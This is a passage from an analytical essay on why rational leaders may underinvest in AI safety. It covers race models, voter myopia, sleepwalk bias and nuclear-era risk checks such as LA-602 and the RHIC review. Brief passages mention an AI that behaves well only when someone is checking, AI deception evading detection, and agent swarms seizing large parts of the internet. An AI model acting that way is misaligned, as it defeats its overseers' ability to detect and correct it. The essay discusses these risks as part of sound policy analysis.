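Some comparisons exaggerate how far spending falls short. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist, uses Jones's results to argue that safety needs over a thousand times as much money. It puts 1 to 8 percent of American GDP at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion. Even 1 percent would come to over $250 million a year for each person in McAleese's count, more than the field could use well any time soon.

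Far more money goes to building AI than to making it safe. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and equipment for AI. That is nearly 600 times the estimate of $1.1 billion for safety. Globaia estimates that $200 to $1,200 is spent on making AI more powerful for every dollar spent on making it safer, depending on what one counts.

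Jones models the whole population as one person deciding how to use one income. But a billionaire or company that pays for safety bears the full cost, while everyone alive shares the benefit. By contrast, the four companies expect to keep the profits from their data centres.

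## Why rational people may still not act

Because everyone shares the benefits of safety research, each company has a reason to leave the work to others. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. Leaders facing this problem could be rational, well informed and afraid of AI, and still build it too fast.

### Miller's race and Salamon's reply

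James Miller made this argument in his book *Singularity Rising*, which *Elites and AI* quotes at length. He imagined that the American and Chinese militaries both wanted superhuman AI and could each develop it slowly or quickly. Going slowly would make the AI less likely to destroy humanity, but the first country to build an obedient superhuman AI would control everything and could shut down its rivals' projects. The United States might therefore hurry whether it expected China to go slowly or quickly, either to win or to avoid losing. China would reason the same way, leaving both in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would rush even though both would prefer that neither did.

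Miller also argued that the danger could attract private investors. He compared an AI company to a racehorse whose odds look too poor to justify a bet until you read that the world will end if she loses. Betting everything then makes sense, because your money would be worthless if she lost. This reasoning suits small investors best. Unlike a bet on a horse, a large investment in AI could help cause the disaster, so a chief executive or a government cannot assume that it would have happened anyway. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why.

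If, as Anna Salamon remarks, nobody profits when AI runs away and kills everyone, then no developer has a reason to want that outcome. Miller's race could still happen, because it only requires developers who will accept a higher chance of catastrophe in return for a better chance of winning. Whether a rational developer would accept that trade depends on the size of the added risk and of the advantage gained.

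### A game with two developers

Suppose that two developers are each deciding whether to be cautious or to race. Each values its own victory at 1, the rival's victory at v and a catastrophe at 0, so nobody profits from a catastrophe. A developer's expected payoff is

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × (chance of winning + chance that the rival wins × v),

where the chances of winning assume that no catastrophe happens. Two cautious developers win equally often and face a 5 percent risk. A lone racer wins 80 percent of the time but raises the risk to 20 percent. If both race, they again win equally often, and the risk is 35 percent.

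Let v be 0.2, meaning each developer thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. If both are cautious, each gets 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.57. A lone racer gets 0.80 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.672, and its cautious rival gets 0.80 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.288. If both race, each gets 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39.

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.672 instead of 0.57 if the rival is cautious, and 0.39 instead of 0.288 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.39 each. If both were cautious, they would get 0.57 each and the risk of catastrophe would be one-seventh as high. This is Miller's prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though Salamon is right that nobody gains from the catastrophe.

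Now suppose racing is more dangerous, with a 50 percent risk if one developer races and 60 percent if both do. A lone racer gets only 0.42, so a developer who expects the rival to be cautious should be cautious too. But a developer who expects the rival to race should still race, because a lone cautious developer gets 0.18 and two racers get 0.24 each. The choice now depends on trust, and each developer should be cautious if it thinks there is more than about a 29 percent chance that the other will be.

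| | v = 0.2, risks of 20% and 35% | v = 0.2, risks of 50% and 60% | v = 0.8, risks of 20% and 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 0.57 each | 0.57 each | 0.855 each |
| Lone racer | 0.672 | 0.42 | 0.768 |
| Lone cautious developer | 0.288 | 0.18 | 0.672 |
| Both race | 0.39 each | 0.24 each | 0.585 each |

*Expected payoffs. The two risks are for one developer racing and for both racing.*

The last column uses the original risks but sets v at 0.8, so each developer would be almost as happy for the rival to win as to win itself. Caution is then the best choice whatever the rival does. With these risks, that holds whenever v is above about 0.52.

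The outcome depends on what developers believe about the danger and about each other, and one mistaken developer can be enough to start a race. Suppose that one believes the lower risks and the other the higher ones, with v at 0.2 for both. The less worried developer will race whatever the other does, and the more worried one, knowing this, does better by racing too. Sinick argued that powerful people tend to be rational, but a tendency is not enough here, because even the least worried of the leading developers has to judge the danger well.

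The founders who wanted to build AGI before a rival they distrusted seem to have assumed a low v. By 2026, some founders were describing a problem of trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable deal was very hard to get. A chief executive risks little by making such statements, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if its rivals stopped.

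### When information about rivals helps

Giving rivals more information about each other may not solve the problem of trust. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concluded that it can make an AI race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value 1 − e corresponds to v in the game above. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

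Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
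|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities. They then have to choose a single level of safety for every situation. With two hostile teams and μ at 2, cutting corners would improve a team's chance of winning too little to justify the danger, so both take every precaution. When the teams know each other's capabilities, a team with a narrow lead takes risks because it can see that its rival might overtake it by doing so. A team with a wide lead can be careful, but close races are common enough to raise the average risk.

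The third row shows that more information sometimes lowers the risk. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot.

The model depends on the strong assumptions that one team takes the whole prize, only the winner's precautions matter, and each team chooses its precautions once. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states that learn about their rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

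Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model companies that respond to each other over time, which changes the value of information. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies improve their technology until they decide to stop for good, and each advance by the leader carries some risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit from advancing past a stopped rival no longer outweighs the added danger. A company that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too.

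If companies learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a company that stops first cannot count on its rival to follow in time. Racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium when each company suspects that the other will never stop, however dangerous the technology becomes. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the companies may either stop at once or race to disaster. With moderate suspicion, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can even do harm, because each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

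In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot reward restraint afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has stopped and can stop in return. A public ranking of AI models mostly shows how capable rivals are. Inspections that confirm a rival's slowdown would give leaders more reason to hold back than a ranking does.

People in a laboratory race also respond strongly to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice also paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers expected less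 unsafe play with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

In an analysis of 338 players, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were almost twice as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. The setback threatened only the player who had taken the risks, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would behave if one player's carelessness could ruin both.

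### Whether a greater danger brings restraint

In the two-developer game, raising the risk turned a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster threatens both whenever the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research. The companies race when this danger is low and hold back to let safety research keep up when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research and more patient companies both favour restraint, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

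The danger may have to be very high before such companies hold back. Suppose that profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both companies raced and by 5 percent if both kept level with safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, keeping level earns the two companies more in total only if racing carries at least about a 5 percent risk of disaster each year, or 39 percent over ten years. Faster-growing profits raise this threshold. The companies in the model tolerate so much danger because they count only their own lost profits. Executives who also value their own lives, or other people's, should slow down at a lower risk.

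The model also suggests that secrecy is harmful because it makes breaking an agreement more tempting. If a company can improve its AI internally for some time before anyone else finds out, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend on the size of the leader's advantage, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain it is that superintelligence can be built, and how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. Both pause if both consider losing control bad enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause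 while the state behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

The danger from a lagging state depends on how hostile the rivals are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not deploy a risky technology until it has caught up.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are still narrow but widening, because experts, governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. The claim about the public is doubtful, since Americans were no more worried about extinction in April 2026 than three years earlier. There is stronger evidence that scientists and executives have become more worried, and their views probably matter more to a government's choice.

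*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a conclusion much less favorable to Sinick. In its model, a greater shared danger widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AI that they expect to do more harm than good. This result and those of the other models may both hold, depending on what each player expects its rival to do. A developer who is sure that the rival will race gains little by being careful alone, because the rival's AI could kill everyone anyway. A greater danger makes restraint more attractive only to players who think that others may also hold back. The paper also suggests that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment by making each developer pay for the risks it imposes on others.

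*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual assumption that racing is best whatever the rival does. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, underestimate the dangers and forget that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, better judgement would be enough to prevent some races, as Sinick hoped.

### Votes for relief, none for preparation

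Elected leaders, even those with no foreign rival, may also lose little by ignoring a disaster that has not happened yet. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* by comparing federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. The spending included both relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

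Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, and one extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect on votes, although it was a far better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in total. The rough 95 percent range is wide, from $3 to $27, but even the low end is well above the $1 spent.

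The US government spent as these incentives would suggest. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, almost sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Between the same periods, spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding a large new firefighting programme, fell from $1.41 per person to $0.53.

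Voters ignored even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so delay does not seem to be the main reason for their indifference. They also rewarded direct relief payments but not collective relief such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for AI safety, which benefits everyone equally but gives voters no direct payments. A president who prevented an AI catastrophe would also find it hard to prove that one would otherwise have happened.

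Healy and Malhotra's results give little support to the hope that a small AI disaster would frighten governments into preventing a large one. Counties that had suffered more damage did not receive significantly more money for preparedness. But comparing counties would miss a national response like the one after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when spending on firefighting grants, mostly meant for terrorism, rose sharply while preparation for natural disasters declined. A government alarmed by an AI disaster might likewise guard against a repeat of that disaster and neglect worse ones. If the first disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive relief or reward politicians for it.

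These results concern American presidents and familiar dangers, and voters' attitudes may be open to change. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which people opposed preparedness spending mainly because they did not know about its advantages over relief, not because they had never lived through a disaster. Most Americans already say they want AI safety rules, but politicians do not yet know whether passing them would win votes. Regulators, company executives and Chinese leaders do not face voters, so the race is the more important problem for them.

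### Sleepwalk bias

The arguments so far explain how disasters could happen despite warnings, but many predicted disasters did not happen. The researcher Stefan Schubert argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming, which he calls sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 because of how they stored dates. Schubert thinks most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity.

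He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction, in his sense, is what the speaker would bet on after allowing for everything people will do. A warning describes what will happen unless people act. Someone who says "AI will kill us all" may mean either. A warning mistaken for a prediction will look too pessimistic if it succeeds.

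Speakers may have a reason to blur the difference between warning what would happen if nobody acted and predicting disaster. Everyone knows that people will take some action, so the warning is easy to ignore. The prediction is more alarming, and may prove false because it prompts people to act. Schubert adds that optimistic predictions can also undermine themselves. If enough people believed Sinick and stopped working on AI risk, the response he predicted would be weaker.

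Commenters gave examples of people who had time to respond to a danger but used it badly. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet its crew sent many lifeboats away partly empty. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people sleepwalk into disaster less often than others expect.

Examples cannot settle this disagreement, because each side can choose the cases that suit it. To measure the bias, someone would have to collect a representative sample of past warnings and compare what each predicted with what happened. Nobody appears to have done this. Even with a complete list of warnings, it would often be unclear whether people prevented a predicted disaster or the danger was never real, and only prevention supports Schubert's view. The list also could not include human extinction, because no one would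 survive to record it.

### Barnett's attentive society

Matthew Barnett applied the idea to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023), which argues that stories about AI catastrophe often assume an "inattentive humanity" that does almost nothing until it is too late. In one such story, an AI creates a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets about it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people would react much more strongly, because oil spills are familiar while AI is poorly understood and becomes more powerful every year.

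Barnett thought that events in 2023 had proved Schubert right. That year, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held hearings and leading scientists warned of extinction. All this happened before AI had done much harm or had much effect on the economy. He attributed the reaction mainly to impressive new language models rather than to campaigning by people already worried about AI, which makes the reaction evidence about the default response to AI risk.

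Barnett also explained why earlier writers had expected less. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team building an AI in a basement. The AI would then improve itself and take over within weeks or hours, so society would have had nothing to react to. By 2023, Barnett considered this scenario very unlikely because companies were releasing increasingly powerful systems to the public. He expected rules to become stricter as capabilities grew, and thought regulators would adapt if evidence showed that AI deception was hard to detect.

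He worried most that governments would regulate badly. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks, even for people who infringed no copyright, and may have discouraged cryptography research. He also accepted that AI might be too hard to control with any ordinary amount of regulation, although he saw no strong evidence of this.

Barnett was right that society would pay attention, but he says less about what attentive leaders do when they are competing with each other. In January 2025, a new president revoked the executive order he had cited. Barnett also forecast that the United States will require tests for deception in the most powerful models by 2035. That could still happen, but such rules would help only if they came before the AI they were meant to control.

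### The five conditions applied to AI

After reading the comments on his post, Schubert listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could prevent it cannot easily see it coming.
3. They can see it, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to outweigh more immediate concerns.
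4. Conflict or free-riding is hard to overcome.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He named the First World War as an example of conflict, climate change as an example of low salience and free-riding, and the 2008 financial crisis as an example of a disaster that was hard to foresee. He thought that people distinguish too little between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that do not. Examining the particular danger is therefore more useful than holding a general belief that humanity copes, or that it never does.

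AI has developed slowly enough for leaders to notice it, but they may not have long to act. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, AI could be able to direct swarms of agents capable of taking control of large parts of the internet if there weren't sufficient safeguards. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If his timeline is right, governments have a serious problem, because they often take years to pass and enforce a law.

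Schubert gave AGI as a possible example of a catastrophe that is hard to see coming. AI agents have already attacked real companies, so parts of the danger are visible. But a failure that engineers can contain does not show whether they could contain a much more capable AI, and the median researcher still considers an extremely bad outcome unlikely. Even Amodei, who runs a company founded on concern about AI risk, thought in 2023 that slowing down made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception. He called for a slowdown only after seeing evidence that this had changed, and by 2026 he considered the situation "totally different".

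AI also meets the salience condition, at least in the United States, where few voters rank it among their main concerns. Leaders there would therefore probably gain few votes by preparing for a disaster that has not happened.

Conflict is the strongest reason to expect too little action. The leading companies compete, and the American government gives rivalry with China as a reason to avoid strict rules. Even companies that want to slow down together may break competition law by agreeing to do so. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei asked for antitrust waivers for this reason, while Altman thought companies could begin without them. Both men also supported giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees have. If those evaluators could confirm that a company had slowed down, they would supply the information that makes restraint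 safer in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but they could not make an unwilling company slow down.

Experts disagree most about technical difficulty. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests the problem is hard even for people who have studied it for years. Barnett is more hopeful. He argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people should be able to tell when an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves behaves badly, and correct it during training. That AI could then help them align a more intelligent one, and so on. The method would fail if an AI at any stage learned to behave well only when someone was checking. If Barnett is right, developers might need only a modest slowdown, which rivals could agree to more easily than a long one.

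## Nuclear weapons

Sinick based part of his optimism on how people had handled earlier dangers, and his main example was nuclear weapons. He later helped MIRI list six features of AGI that a past case should share if it is to reveal how policy-makers would handle AGI:

1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience of it when it arrives.
3. A good outcome may require solving a difficult problem of global coordination.
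4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

These features rule out some comparisons. The eradication of smallpox is a poor match, despite the remarkable global cooperation it took, because the disease was thousands of years old and a number of countries had already eliminated it. A severe solar storm could damage satellites and power grids, but even the highest cost estimate Sinick found, $30 billion a year, was too small for a useful comparison. MIRI also thought climate change was a poor guide, partly because it threatens policy-makers much less than it threatens poor people in poor countries. It considered the 2008 financial crisis a somewhat better guide.

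Nuclear weapons have most of the six features. Scientists discovered how to split uranium in December 1938, and the United States used two atomic bombs less than seven years later, so governments had little time to prepare and no experience with such weapons. Controlling the weapons required agreement between hostile countries, and an all-out war could have killed the leaders who started it. But the danger was much easier to understand than AI risk, at least after Hiroshima, because a bomb has no goals and leaders had seen it work. Leaders who managed nuclear weapons well might therefore still fail with AI, but serious mistakes with nuclear weapons are stronger evidence that leaders will handle AI badly.

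### Famous cases and lucky survivors

Sinick had studied only a few cases, so MIRI drew no confident conclusions from them. MIRI had committed in advance to publishing its whole correspondence with him, which let readers see whether either side had left out inconvenient cases. Publishing the correspondence could not correct for which cases came to mind, however. Historians write much more about wars, crashes and last-minute rescues than about dangers that officials quietly removed or warnings that everybody ignored without harm. A list of famous cases could therefore make leaders look either better or worse than they usually are.

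Survivorship causes a different problem, because people can only study disasters that left somebody alive. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, then people's memories of peace are no evidence that their leaders were careful. Suppose that careful leaders would have had a 5 percent chance of stumbling into nuclear war during the Cold War, and reckless leaders a 50 percent chance. Given a thousand Earths with each kind of leader, about 950 of the careful Earths and 500 of the reckless ones would avoid war. Peace would therefore seem to favour careful leadership by 1.9 to 1, but everyone left alive on either kind of Earth would remember peace.

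The problem is smaller if many people survive. If war killed half of humanity, 97 percent of the people left on the careful Earths would remember peace, compared with 67 percent on the reckless ones. Remembering peace would then be evidence for careful leaders by a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to count observers this way. In the 2013 discussion, one participant argued that most nuclear wars would have left too many survivors for this effect to explain away the long peace. That seems correct for nuclear war, though not for a disaster that kills everyone.

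### Leo Szilard's warnings

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began to think about how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if one neutron could make an atom release two, those two could start a chain reaction in other atoms. Katja Grace, who also surveyed AI researchers, studied his case because people cite him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the danger. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her study, he correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

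Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard wanted the British authorities to pay for research, but they were not interested. Wellerstein thought physicists had good reason to ignore Szilard, because nobody knew of a reaction that would behave as he imagined, and he planned to begin his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein called him half crank and half visionary. An official in 1935 would have had no obvious way to distinguish Szilard from other people with equally speculative fears.

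The discovery of fission supplied the reaction Szilard needed. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart describes how Szilard then tried to stop physicists from publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. When he approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but for Fermi this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while for Szilard it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

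By early April 1939 Szilard and his friends had nevertheless won over the Columbia group, another laboratory in Washington, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and two prominent British physicists. Under their plan, scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would comply. His team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. As far as the team knew, the proposal came from two refugees with little standing, and a mistaken American press report suggested that the secret was already out. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

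On 22 April the team published its estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research. It may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

Szilard had more success the following year. Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but withheld the result after a senior colleague also asked. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, but that this may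 have mattered little because the programme fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons in 1939. Their letter led only to a small committee that paid for experiments, so Wellerstein disagrees with the popular histories that often describe it as the beginning of the Manhattan Project. In his account, the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb fairly easily. The chairman of the American committee did not pass on their report, and a visitor from Britain had to persuade Vannevar Bush in person. Bush, who directed much of America's wartime science, had the power Szilard lacked to turn a small investigation into a bomb programme.

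Sinick expected leaders to work to avert dangers they learned of. But in 1939 the discovery that frightened physicists also showed governments that they could build a new weapon. The Americans built a bomb partly because they feared a German one, much as people later founded AI companies partly because they feared a rival's AI. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the Americans were mistaken to think they were in a race, because in 1942 Germany decided against a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. On this view, their fear mainly caused nuclear weapons to be built sooner.

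### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists also had to consider whether their bomb might destroy the world. Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, raised this possibility at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California. He wondered whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere burned.

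Sinick believed that the physicists had dismissed this idea without much double-checking. A commenter on *Elites and AI* called that a myth and pointed to LA-602, a Los Alamos report that analyses the question in detail. Another commenter replied that the report dates from August 1946, a year after the first explosion. The dispute therefore depends mainly on what the physicists had worked out before the test of July 1945.

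Manhattan Project scientists had done a good deal to assess the danger that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan in 1942 to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. In an interview that Horgan reprinted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller then assigned the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, whose much better calculations settled it. Fermi jokingly took bets on the end of the world just before the test, but Bethe worried only that the bomb would fail to go off.

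Sinick was wrong to think that the physicists barely checked, but their checking had limits. Although Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed that experiments were necessary, by the time of the test nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists who did the calculations also worked for the project whose safety they were judging, and no independent group reviewed their work.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in LA-602. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. The main loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The three men deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where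 losses were 1.6 times gains. Nuclear explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

The report nevertheless acknowledged that a more complicated form of burning might conceivably sustain itself. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide contamination. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Scientists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reactions, and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

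The widely repeated estimate that the chance of catastrophe was about three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton had approved the test after calculations put the risk slightly below that figure. Bethe said that she had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Compton never seems to have corrected her, and that LA-602 contains nothing from which anyone could derive such a number.

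Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but confident nuclear calculations could still be badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

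### Did risk checking improve?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Members of the public worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but mentioned that the collider might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn everything it touched into more of itself. Wilczek thought such a disaster implausible, but his remark led to many alarming news stories. The laboratory then appointed him and three other physicists to review the danger.

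The revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, argues that a strangelet could do harm only if four unlikely conditions all held. For example, it would need a negative electric charge, while theory strongly suggests a positive one. They also note that fast-moving nuclei from space have struck similar nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times without destroying it, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC. They admit that this argument fails under odd enough assumptions about strangelets, such as that only gold nuclei produce them, so their main case for safety rests on theory.

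The participant who contrasted this review with LA-602 in 2013 was repeating a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, which LessWrong readers revisited in *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*. Yudkowsky considered the RHIC review public relations, blamed publicity for the loss of candour since LA-602, and suggested that only a secret report could still be honest. In *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, a discussion of the post, he added that both dangers deserved careful analysis, though not a ban. One commenter suggested instead that Teller was free to admit doubts because the military would pay for his work anyway.

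Kent found a serious problem in the first version of the RHIC review. Under one set of cautious assumptions, the survival of the Moon showed only that the risk of destroying the Earth was below about 1 in 10,000 over ten years. The reviewers had called this "a comfortable margin of error". The figure was an upper limit, so the real risk could have been far smaller, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, the reviewers dropped the phrase and made no further judgement about how much risk was acceptable. Their refined calculations lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000.

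This history supports part of Yudkowsky's accusation. The laboratory chose the reviewers, and they first responded to a poor limit with reassurance. Kent wrote that the government had approved the experiment based partly on the original text, and that Brookhaven's website still linked to that text in April 2003. But he could correct the mistake only because the review was public. LA-602 stayed secret until 1979, so for 33 years outsiders could not have found an error in it.

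Regulators have also held government laboratories to a lower standard than private companies. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) notes that American agencies often act when a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but decide for themselves whether their own experiments are safe enough. By 2016, the government had upgraded the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. Johnson argues that courts should be able to review such decisions, because agencies are likely to misjudge the risks of work they want to do.

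Checking improved in one respect when CERN, the European physics laboratory, reviewed the safety of its own larger collider in 2008. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that a collider is safe, because dangerous particles from space might pass straight through the Earth, while slower ones from a collider might stay inside it. CERN's reviewers addressed this weakness with evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the particles from space and have survived them for billions of years.

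Sinick expected risk checking to increase over time. The three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that checking became more public and thorough but not more independent. The same combination would be dangerous in AI, where a company testing its own model has far more money at stake than a physics laboratory does.

### From the Franck Report to the Baruch Plan

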